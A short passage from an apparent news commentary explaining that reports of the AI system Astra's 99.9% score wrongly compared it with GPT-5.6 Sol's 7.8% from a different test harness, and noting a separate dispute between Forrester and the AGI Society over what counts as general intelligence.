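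A simpler cause of the confusion over Astra was that many news reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had earned that score on the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. TNW admits it made this mistake too. Naming the harness beside each score would have prevented it, without anyone defining intelligence. That would not settle the disagreement between Forrester and the AGI Society, though, because they differ about how much a system has to do, and for how long, before it counts.
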